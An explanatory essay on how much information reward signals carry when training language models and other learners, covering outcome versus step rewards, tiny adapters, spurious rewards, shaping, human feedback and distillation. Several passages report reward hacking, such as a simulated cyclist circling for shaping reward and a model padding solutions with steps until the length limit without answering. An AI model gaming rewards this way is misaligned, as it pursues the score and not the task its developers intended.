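A task with 20 steps and two options at each step has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences. A learner that treats each sequence as a separate item would need data on nearly all of them. But if the total reward is a sum of step rewards, each of which depends only on the current situation and action, the learner can use the totals to work out how much each choice contributes. In this example, it needs to find only 21 numbers, which are the total reward for one baseline sequence and the difference in reward between the two options at each of the 20 steps. Without noise, 21 well-chosen episodes are enough, because each gives one equation. With noise, the learner needs more episodes, but it still doesn't need to see every sequence.

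The main assumption is data coverage: the actions a good policy would take, in the situations it would reach, must appear reasonably often in the data. This leaves out getting a first success, which is often the hardest part of learning from final results. Suppose exactly one of the million sequences earns a reward. If a verdict comes after every step, a single attempt reveals all 20 correct options, but if it comes only at the end, the task is the same as the earlier Needle search for a string of 20 digits, which takes more than half a million attempts. The theorem does not contradict this, because data that contain the rewarded sequence once in a million episodes have very poor coverage.

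Coverage is also hard to achieve for language models. A language model's situation is the entire text so far, so data that cover the last step of a good solution must include the whole solution.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie suggest that any gap between the two kinds of feedback in experiments probably comes from weak algorithms rather than a real shortage of information. They may be right, but the theorem only modestly supports this. A polynomial factor can be large in practice (a quadratic factor is 2,500 for 50 steps), and an 8% advantage is well within what the theorem allows.

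*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, studies learners that collect their own data. It gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from final results when some fixed distribution of data could cover everything any policy might do. It also proves that in certain tasks, learning from final results takes exponentially more episodes than learning from rewards at each step.

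Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also show how to turn final results into step rewards if the learner can complete a partial solution many times and check the answers. The reward for a step is its advantage, which is how much the step changes the chance that a fixed policy will reach the right answer. Suppose that policy succeeds 30 times in 100 from the start of a problem, 45 times after the first step, 20 after the second and 60 after the third. If the fourth step gives the right answer, the step rewards are +0.15, −0.25, +0.40 and +0.40.

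These add up to 0.70, which is the final result (1) minus the starting chance of success (0.30). If the fourth step had given a wrong answer, its reward would have been −0.60 and the total −0.30. The intermediate figures always cancel, so whichever solver earns the most step reward also gets the most answers right, even if the policy used to calculate the rewards is poor. If each step were instead rewarded with the chance of success itself, a solver with a 0.9 chance could collect another 0.9 for every harmless step it added, without getting more answers right. Using advantages takes extra computation, since running 100 completions from the start and 100 after each of the first three steps comes to 400 for a single four-step solution.

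## Reward signals in the training of language models

A language model learns a great deal in pretraining, before its developers train it by reward. It reads trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it, so every token serves as a label. The developers then give it tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass tests. The model makes perhaps 16 attempts at each task, and a checking program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, a widely used policy gradient method, compares each reward with the group's average. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so in the simplest version a right attempt counts as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25. The method then makes the tokens in right attempts slightly more probable and those in wrong attempts slightly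 less probable. When all 16 attempts earn the same reward, each counts as zero and the model learns nothing from them.

A language model's attempt at a problem can run to more than 10,000 tokens, but a reward that only marks it right or wrong carries at most one bit of information. OpenAI used this kind of reward to train o1 and o3, which were far better at reasoning than its earlier models.

### Counting bits against adapter size

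If rewards carry so little information, the change they make to a model should take very little space to store. John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines tested this prediction in *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025.

In the policy gradient rule, each update is a direction multiplied by the attempt's reward relative to the average. Anyone who has the model and the text of the attempt can calculate the direction without knowing what the trainer rewards. Only the relative reward depends on what the trainer wants, so an update cannot carry more information about it than the relative reward does. This limit is the same for models of any size, and comparing attempts within a group does not raise it.

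One experiment used about 10,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. The results of those roughly 320,000 attempts carry at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, which comes to 5.3 million attempts and at most 5.3 million bits. Both totals are maximums because a result carries a full bit only when the pass rate is one half.

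The team compared these counts with the size of an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that developers train while keeping the original weights fixed. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, changes each table of weights by adding the product of two much smaller tables. At rank 1, the smallest setting, these tables are a single column and a single row. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights, but its rank-1 adapter has only 8,192 numbers. For all of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, a rank-1 adapter has about 3 million numbers, nearly ten for every bit in the MATH experiment.

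As predicted, rank-1 adapters learned from rewards as well as full training did. On both MATH and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak accuracy whether the team trained every weight or only the adapter. The team chose Llama because the Qwen models' pretraining data had already improved their mathematics, which makes it harder to measure what rewards add. It then trained Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder set of problems, and again found almost identical progress at every adapter size. Both full training and adapter training led to longer solutions in which the model checked its work and backtracked.

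When models were trained on written examples, by contrast, small adapters matched full training at first but then fell behind, apparently because they ran out of capacity. Text carries roughly one bit per token for a pretrained model, so 10,000 solutions of 1,000 tokens each would hold about 10 million bits.

These experiments are consistent with the count but do not test it closely, because 3 million numbers can store far more than 320,000 bits. The limit may apply only to policy gradient methods. Schulman and colleagues note that a learner could get more information from each attempt if it also predicted what its surroundings will do.

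### Training thirteen numbers

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made the adapter much smaller. Their method, TinyLoRA, adds fixed, random patterns of change to the model's weight tables and trains only the strength of each pattern. Adjusting one strength changes many weights at once. Since many tables can share the same strengths, the whole adapter can shrink to a single number.

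The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion weights, on the 7,500 training problems in GSM8K. The model went through the problems three times and made four attempts at each one, so it received at most 90,000 bits of reward. Training adjusted only thirteen numbers of 16 bits each, so everything the model learned from its rewards had to fit in 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

Training 13 parameters by reward raised accuracy on new problems from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised training on written solutions reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. It reportedly needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well as training by reward.

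The untrained model's score is uncertain, however. The paper's text gives 76%, but one of its tables gives 88.2% on the same test. If the higher figure is right, training 13 numbers added about 3 points, not 15, and supervised training at that size made the model worse. A different prompt or answer format could explain the discrepancy, in which case part of the 15-point gain may have come from the model learning to present its answers as the checker expected.

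Harder tests leave more room for improvement. For these, the team trained on 8,523 difficult problems and took the figures for the untrained model and for full training from earlier work:

| Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
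| 100,352 | 92.8% | 78.0% | 16.7% | 54.6% |
| 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

MATH-500 is a sample of 500 competition problems, and AIME is a demanding American school competition. Training thirteen numbers gave about two-thirds of the average improvement from training every weight, and training 196 gave 87%. This is better evidence than the GSM8K result, although differences between the two teams' set-ups may account for some of it.

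Morris and colleagues explain the advantage of rewards by separating useful bits from noise. A model's own attempts vary randomly in many ways, and only the reward indicates which variations help. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and checks its result in half of them, passing 60% of the time when it checks and 40% when it does not. It also writes "thus" in half of its attempts and "so" in the other half, which has no effect on whether it passes. The pass rate will be about 20 points higher with checking, while the pass rates for the two words will typically differ by about 3 points through chance. After 100,000 attempts, the chance difference shrinks to about 0.3 points. A model that instead learns from written solutions whose author always checks and always writes "thus" has to copy both habits, because nothing in the examples shows which one matters.

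This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not test it in isolation. The written solutions came from the dataset, so the model also had to learn someone else's way of writing. The team acknowledges that supervised training on the model's own solutions might give different results.

Thirteen numbers are too few to contain a method for solving word problems. The team suggests that the model already contained the knowledge and mainly had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Two other results fit this. Larger Qwen models needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their best performance, and Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to do equally well. With fewer than five trained numbers, Llama barely improved.

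### Ord's estimate of the cost

The philosopher Toby Ord drew a gloomier conclusion from the same count. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he estimated that moving from pretraining to reward training cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. The estimate assumes that processing a token costs about the same in both:

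| Stage of training | Assumption | Most bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Start of pretraining | The next token could be any of about 100,000 | 16 |
| Most of pretraining | The model can already predict much of the text | 3 |
| Rewards for long mathematical solutions | One result per 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 |
| Rewards for long practical tasks | One result per 1,000,000 tokens | 0.000001 |

Ord based the 10,000 on DeepSeek's R1, which used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and 23,000 in a later one. The million is a guess. The evaluator METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens for each of a set of software and research tasks, but Ord did not know how many of these o3 used to write its output.

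Ord checked the pretraining figure against the size of GPT-4. He assumed that the model had about 10¹² weights, or 3 × 10¹³ bits of storage, and had read 10¹³ tokens, which gives 3 bits of storage per token. This matches the pretraining figure, but it counts every bit of computer memory in a weight. Thinking Machines cites research that found neural networks can store only about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, GPT-4 could have kept about 0.2 bits per token, which is still 2,000 times the ceiling for reward training on long mathematical solutions.

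Ord adds that a ceiling does not measure what a model learns, that partial credit could raise the ceiling for rewards, and that much of the internet is hardly worth learning. The last point matters more than the estimate reflects. The exact wording of a hasty comment may carry many bits, but hardly any of them help a model solve equations, whereas a pass-or-fail result always concerns success at the task. One bit per attempt can therefore improve performance at a chosen task faster than thousands of bits mostly unrelated to it.

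The same rewards improve a weaker model much less, so relevance does not explain everything. Mao and colleagues also trained saved versions of OLMo 2 with correct rewards on arithmetic word problems. A version that had read 34 billion tokens gained only 0.4 percentage points in 500 steps, while one that had read 3.9 trillion tokens went from 2.5% to an average of 82%. A model that seldom succeeds also gets less information from its rewards, which might account for part of the difference. But two other versions both started at 3.5%, and their best runs ended at 8.5% and 55%. Models with the same starting score can thus improve by different amounts because of what they learned in pretraining.

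There is little dispute about how many bits a model receives. That number limits how much the model can learn from its rewards, but a strong model may need to learn very little, such as that it should check its work. Ord's estimate is therefore a poor guide to how quickly such a model will improve, though it is a much better guide when the task requires a lot of information the model lacks. Nobody could teach a model a language from scratch by marking 10,000-token essays right or wrong, because the model would almost never write a correct one and would need far more bits than the marks could supply.

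Ord also suggests that the shortage will narrow the range of skills that models learn. Pretraining on all kinds of text teaches many skills that nobody chose, whereas rewards concern only the tasks developers set. He notes that a DeepMind program could play Go better than any human but could not beat a child at noughts and crosses. His hypothesis is reasonable, since the argument about relevance also implies that each reward improves a narrow set of skills. But his examples are game-playing programs that had no pretraining, so they do not show how narrow the effects are in a language model.

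### Guarantees for new problems

A small update has another advantage, which is that it leaves little room for memorising the training problems. Suppose an update takes C bits to write down. There are 2^C possible updates of that length, and a poor one could do well on the training problems by luck. If someone picks an update in advance and tests it on m random problems, the probability that its score exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²). Multiplying by 2^C gives a limit on the probability that any of the updates is so lucky. If that probability is to be no more than δ, the possible error is

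ε = √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

With 500,000 problems, an update of 10,000 bits and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 8.3 percentage points. For a rank-1 adapter with 3 million 16-bit numbers, the formula gives a bound of 577 points, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 100 points.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved a version of this limit that also covers the randomness in a model's answers, then produced updates small enough to use it. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, puts the space available for an update at a few kilobytes, less than 1/500 the size of a rank-1 adapter for the model they used.

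They first used reward to train a teacher, a copy of Qwen3.5-4B with an ordinary adapter. A second copy, with a TinyLoRA adapter, then made its own attempts and learned from the teacher's token-by-token guidance on them. Finally, they rounded each trained number to one of five values, so each number takes about 2.3 bits. They did this for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries, using 439,000 to 2.5 million training problems in each.

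The small models kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. With 95% confidence, their accuracy on new problems of the same kind was at least 9–51% above that of the untrained model. These guaranteed minimums were fairly tight, at 6–11% below the measured accuracy. When a TinyLoRA model learned directly from rewards, without a teacher, the guaranteed minimum was 15% lower on average.

This is strong evidence that reward training can teach more than the answers to particular problems. But the guarantee depends only on the size of the final update, not on the method used to find it, so it does not measure how many bits the rewards supplied. It also does not cover new kinds of problem, and nobody has shown that updates this small work as well for the much larger models companies deploy. Some of the gain may come from better formatting, because the general-knowledge test, for example, counted an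 answer only if the model put it in a box.

### Training on failures alone

GRPO raises the probability of correct attempts and lowers that of incorrect ones. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested the two effects separately on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B. It measured results by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

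Training only on wrong attempts improved both models' pass@k at every k up to 256, and often matched or beat GRPO and PPO, another standard method. Training only on right attempts raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at high k, because the models' attempts became less varied. A version of the full method that gave more weight to failures improved pass@k overall on three sets of problems.

A language model can learn a lot from feedback that only marks its answers as wrong, because punishing one answer mainly favours the alternatives that were already probable. Punishing "stork", for example, favours "heron" if the model already gave "heron" a high probability. When a model is punished for a wrong solution, probability moves to its other solutions, many of which are right after good pretraining. Training only on successes instead concentrates probability on solutions that the model already finds,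 at the expense of less common ones that might solve other problems.

The information in a failure also depends on how plausible the wrong answer was. To a program that gave "stork" a probability of 0.5, "not a stork" conveys one bit. If it gave "trout" a probability of 0.025, "not a trout" conveys only 0.04 bits. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, similarly found that plausible wrong answers in multiple-choice tests had more influence than other wrong answers. During one phase of training, a method that used wrong answers improved the model much more per example than training on right answers alone. Training on right answers also did little to make the model reject plausible mistakes. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) applies this idea by training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning for use in training.

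Both models in the negative-reinforcement experiment belong to the Qwen family, so they could probably produce many good alternatives to a penalized solution. A model with little mathematical ability would more often replace one wrong solution with another.

### Training with random rewards

Random rewards carry no information about whether an answer is correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used them to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded, according to the paper's conference abstract. Even rewarding wrong answers produced large gains.

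Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a limit in GRPO on how far one round of training can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12 or fall only to 0.08. A token with a probability of 0.9 can fall only to 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, and since no probability can exceed 1, the limit never stops it from rising. Random rewards push both tokens up and down equally often, so the limit slightly favors tokens that are already probable. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one habit that was already probable was reasoning in the style of computer code, which tended to go with right answers.

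*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the bias from clipping is too small to account for the gains from random rewards, which also appear in some models outside the Qwen family. It proposes that accurate models do better under such rewards because they write fewer wrong attempts that could earn a reward by chance.

The model may also have seen the test before. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, reports an experiment in which models saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest of the text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The effect of random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test, and the Llama and OLMo 2 models in the original study improved little or got worse.

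Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise the simpler objection that several studies of reward training, including the one by Shao's team, underestimated the untrained model's accuracy. They compared the published starting scores with those from the models' developers and from standardised tests. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's team, strengthens the objection by describing a meaningless prompt that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4% on MATH-500 without any training. If irrelevant text can do nearly as much as random rewards, much of the 21.4-point gain probably came from abilities the model already had but did not use with the default prompt.

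The gains that Mao and colleagues found with random rewards were on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised tests cannot be the whole explanation. They also tested whether the quality of the attempts explains the difference between models. They took one version of OLMo 2 from the end of its main pretraining and another from shortly afterwards, when it had begun to read more carefully chosen material. Both versions then learned from exactly the same stored attempts with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each:

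| Who wrote the attempts | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later version gained more from either set of attempts. Both versions had the same attempts and rewards, so the same number of wrong answers earned a reward by chance, and some other property of the model must have mattered. Results varied widely between runs, with one ending at 80% and many gaining little.

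Mao and colleagues describe three stages in the development of OLMo 2. In the first, neither correct nor random rewards help. In the second, correct rewards help a great deal, but random ones hardly help at all. In the third, some runs with random rewards also produce large gains. Researchers who want to find out what a model learned from a reward therefore also need to test a random reward on the same model.

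### New abilities or existing ones

These results raise the question of whether rewards ever teach a language model anything new. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reward training by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains how to interpret this comparison. If the trained model does better at k = 1 but not when both models get hundreds of attempts, training has mostly made it better at finding solutions it could already find. If it solves problems that the original cannot solve even with hundreds of attempts, training has expanded the range of problems it can solve. Yue's team usually found that the original model caught up with the trained one as k increased, and sometimes overtook it.

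Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same pattern and then looked at which changes mattered. On 120 AIME problems, they compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained by GRPO. They also built a hybrid of the two, in which a program compares the models' most probable next tokens at every step. If these match, the program samples the next token from the original model's probabilities; otherwise it uses the trained model's choice.

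| Attempts per problem (k) | Original model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model supplied about 4% of the hybrid's tokens, yet in the team's main run these recovered 90.5% of the improvement at k = 1. A few token choices can change the rest of a solution. The hybrid's solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, compared with 6,500 for the trained model and 3,200 for the original.

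The trained model usually began with "Alright", and making the original model begin with that word recovered 35% of the gain. The later choices were harder to imitate. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but a fixed rule that inserted "Wait" after certain formulas cut the original model's accuracy from 10% to 4.5%. The trained model had apparently learned when to pause, and the word itself was of little use. In a sample of successful solutions, most of the token replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

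The team also tested whether the training had only made the model's likely solutions more likely, by using a method called power sampling to do the same to the original model. This helped slightly on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME. Reward training had therefore changed which choices were most likely, though the changes were few.

The hybrid's result at k = 256 complicates the view that reward training only narrows a model's abilities. The hybrid solved 6.1 percentage points more problems than the trained model, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0. Its 5.9-point lead over the original model could be due to chance. The trained model's choices can apparently help on problems it seldom solves itself, perhaps because its own attempts are too similar.

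Pass@k is also an imperfect test of ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. An original model that gives varied answers can therefore score higher by luck at high k, without a valid solution. And since a language model usually gives every possible text some probability, it would eventually write any solution if it had enough attempts. Calling a solution "new" can then only mean that the original model would need an impractical number of attempts to write it.

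Suppose a solution requires 20 steps, and the original model takes each step correctly half the time. It can take every step, but it completes the whole solution only about once in a million attempts. If training raises the probability of each correct step to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time. Zhang and colleagues cite work on both sides of the dispute, including a 2025 paper in which Lifan Yuan and colleagues argue that models learn new skills from rewards by combining old ones. The 20-step example shows that this claim can be compatible with the view that rewards select among existing abilities.

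The first reward is hard to get, because nearly every group of attempts at the complete problem would consist entirely of failures. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* makes the same point about standard training, in which the problems that most require new reasoning provide no signal. It proposes a curriculum, the graded sequence of lessons that Minsky recommended in 1961.

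## Adding other channels: hints, step scores, comparisons and words

A curriculum makes a first success more likely, but the learner still gets only one verdict per attempt. Trainers can also give more feedback on each attempt, for instance by rewarding progress, scoring individual steps or explaining in words what went wrong.

### Rewarding progress

Engineers often add small rewards for getting closer to a goal, a practice called shaping. The learner may then collect the small rewards and never finish the task. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles, because it was rewarded for the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

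Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which gives every situation a number for how promising it looks. When the learner moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres, and γ is 1. Riding 10 metres closer then earns 10 and riding 10 metres away costs 10, so a full circle earns nothing.

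This also works with discounting. Over three moves, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the situations in between cancel. If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever route the learner took. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy does not change. The step rewards that Jia, Rakhlin and Xie calculated from a solver's chance of success have this form, with that chance as the potential.

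Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, can make a worse policy come out best unless the designer knows more about the task. They traced several well-known shaping failures to rewards that did not come from a potential.

Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for several common methods, a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial estimates include the potential. This kind of shaping therefore gives the learner the designer's guess about which situations are promising. The learner needs much less exploration when the guess is good, and it can correct errors in the guess from experience.

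The guarantee covers only the best policy, and a learner that does not reach it may behave differently with shaping than without. Designers also find it hard to express everything they know as a potential. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successful robot learning had used simpler extra rewards that lack the guarantee.

### Trainers with a button

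A trainer watching the learner can often judge its progress without being able to write a formula for it. If the trainer can press "good", press "bad" or do nothing after each of 100 actions, the responses carry up to 158 bits, compared with at most one bit for a single good-or-bad verdict at the end.

However, people use the buttons for more than scoring past actions. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. The participants could send a reward between −1 and +1 at any time, and could click on an object to link the reward to it. The instructions described these rewards as feedback.

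Fifteen of the 18 people rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing useful with either object, so they can only have meant "use this next". But the learning program treated every reward as feedback on what had just happened, so if Sophie had just turned to face the shelf, it credited the turn.

About 70% of the rewards were positive, and most trainers favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Some said she would learn better from praise. Trainers also gave more rewards per action as training went on, apparently because they could see that their feedback was working, although a standard learner would have benefited more from early rewards.

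All but one of the participants still managed to teach the task. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal changed the robot so that it could accept guidance about its next action as well as feedback, letting people pass on more of what they already knew. A second group of users got significantly better results on several measures.

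In TAMER, a method that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009, the learner builds a model that predicts how the trainer will rate each action, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It does not add up future ratings as it would ordinary rewards, because a person who presses "good" has usually considered the consequences already. In Tetris, people trained it to clear about 65 lines per game by the third game, when learners that relied on the game's own score had cleared almost none. The trainer's judgement helped TAMER learn quickly but also limited how well it could play, and after thousands of games the best of the score-based learners cleared hundreds of thousands of lines.

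TAMER assumes that the same action in the same situation deserves the same rating throughout training. James MacGlashan and colleagues found in 2017 that people don't rate that way. Someone teaching a dog to sit may praise a half-crouch on the first day and ignore it a week later. The press then reports whether the action was better than the learner's usual behaviour. Their method, COACH, uses the press f directly in the policy gradient rule:

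change in w = α × f × ∂ln P(a)/∂w.

The COACH update is REINFORCE with the trainer's feedback f in place of r − b, the reward minus a baseline, so the trainer supplies the baseline without knowing it. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, including following a ball.

Both methods require someone to watch the learner practise, which is impractical when practice takes millions of steps.

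### Comparing two attempts

People also find it hard to give consistent scores, but they can usually tell which of two attempts is better. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used such judgements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was closer to the desired behaviour. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 of these comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

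The method has three parts that run at the same time:

1. The robot practises and the program records clips of its movements.
2. A person compares some pairs of clips, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict the choices.
3. A standard reinforcement learning method trains the robot, using the reward model's output as the reward.

The reward model gives every moment a score. If the scores in clip A add up to R(A) and those in clip B to R(B), it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

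1/(1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))).

If the totals are 2 for A and 1 for B, the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 73%. If the person chooses B, training lowers the scores of moments like those in A and raises the scores of moments like those in B.

A comparison carries about one bit, so 900 of them carry about 900 bits, or slightly more if people can also call the clips equal. People judged less than 1% of the robot's experience, but it received a reward at every step because the reward model could score movements that nobody had rated. These rewards held no more information about what people wanted than the 900 answers did. But the answers only had to convey what a backflip looks like. The robot learned how to move its joints in the simulator, where it could easily practice many times.

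The team tried to make each answer more informative by training several reward models and asking about pairs on which they disagreed. Such a comparison resembles a halving question, because neither answer is certain in advance. The method did not help on every task, and it made the results worse on some.

Developers later used comparisons to train language models. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), cites OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 as an example. A version with 1.3 billion weights outperformed the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI also trained InstructGPT on answers that people had written, so comparisons were not the only cause of the improvement.

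### Scoring every step

A comparison shows which solution is better but not where the worse one went wrong. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually by how likely that step is to be on a correct path. Human markers are expensive, so developers often estimate these scores automatically, for example by finishing a partial solution many times and checking the answers.

Recent results are mixed. TANGO (2025) trains a second model to check the steps and turns that model's judgements into scores. *STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with rewarding only the final answer. For a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, step scores raised the average on five mathematics tests from 37.0% to 46.1%. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the average rose only from 32.3% to 33.5%.

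Step scores did worse in a 2026 student project at Stanford University. In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with three kinds of reward and otherwise identical settings. The untrained model solved 37.5% of the test problems. Rewards for the final answer raised this to about 52%. Step scores raised it to about 48% within 20 to 40 rounds, but it then fell to zero because the model had learned to keep adding steps until it hit the length limit, without giving an answer.

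Gernitis attributes the collapse to the way the program added up the scores. The program counted every line as a step and credited each one with the scores of all the steps after it. This made the updates up to nine times larger than normal and meant a longer solution could collect more reward. The cyclist rode in circles for a similar reason. The collapse happened in every run with step scores, so it was not bad luck, but it is evidence against this way of adding up scores more than against step scores in general. A potential-based version would have removed the reward for extra steps.

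The source of the scores also matters. A checking program can compare a final answer with the correct one, but the process reward model in this experiment had no access to the correct answer and scored steps only on whether they looked plausible.

### A teacher that grades every token

A stronger language model can give even more detailed feedback. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own attempt, and a teacher model then reports how probable it would have considered each token. The reward for a token is

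ln P(teacher) − ln P(student).

Suppose the student gave "multiply" a probability of 0.5 at some point in its solution. The reward is −2.3 if the teacher would have given it 0.05, and +0.59 if the teacher would have given it 0.9. The student's average reward is highest when its probabilities match the teacher's. An attempt of 10,000 tokens receives 10,000 grades, one for each token.

Copying the teacher's solutions also provides feedback on every token, but only in situations the teacher gets into. A student that makes a mistake the teacher would never make has seen no examples of how to recover. Grading the student's own attempts avoids this problem.

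Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, gives the example of a question about how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan. The student treated it as arithmetic and ignored that ice melts. The teacher gave low grades to the tokens that began the wrong line of thought, but did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from everything before it. A pass-or-fail reward would have penalised every token equally.

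The company reports that this method needed 50 to 100 times less computation than reinforcement learning. It first trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reward on mathematics problems for 70 steps. It then used that model as the teacher for a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base, which reached the same score in fewer than 10 steps. Each step also took less computation, because distillation worked with shorter attempts and smaller batches.

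The saving therefore applies only to learning a policy that reinforcement learning has already found. Anyone without that policy would have to run the reward training first and then the distillation. Thinking Machines Lab draws much the same conclusion, suggesting that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, which can be taught quickly once found.

An earlier result from the Qwen team is closer to the choice developers usually face. Reinforcement learning raised a small model's score on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 67.6% using 17,920 hours of processor time, while distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800 hours, about a tenth as much. These figures exclude the processor time needed to train the teacher, but a developer that already has a strong model can use it for many students.

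In another test, Thinking Machines Lab trained a student on a single mathematics problem. After 5,120 attempts at it, the student roughly matched the teacher's AIME score. Right-or-wrong rewards on one problem often lead a model to memorise the answer, but here nearly all the information came from the teacher's grades rather than the problem.

Distillation does not always work so well. When Gernitis used it for the third kind of reward, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher, the student reached only about 43%, compared with 52% for right-or-wrong rewards. The grades rewarded the student for resembling the teacher, which is not quite the same as answering correctly. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the student and teacher need compatible ways of thinking, and that the teacher must have abilities the student did not encounter in training. *On Policy Distillation*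 (2026), a summary of another paper, adds that token grades can be unreliable on long tasks. Developers of the most capable models also have no stronger model to use as a teacher.

Gernitis mainly wanted to test whether feedback with more bits needs a larger adapter to store what the model learns. Rank-1 adapters matched full training with all three kinds of reward, so a larger adapter was not needed. But a rank-1 adapter for this model still holds about a million numbers, and the model may have had very little to store, since distillation improved its accuracy by only about five points.

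### Explaining in words

A score of 0.8 could mean that an answer is correct but too long, or that it is short but full of typing errors. A written critique can identify the fault and suggest a fix. A language model can use the critique to revise its answer, but this improves only that answer. Training has to improve the model's first attempts, which it makes without a critique.

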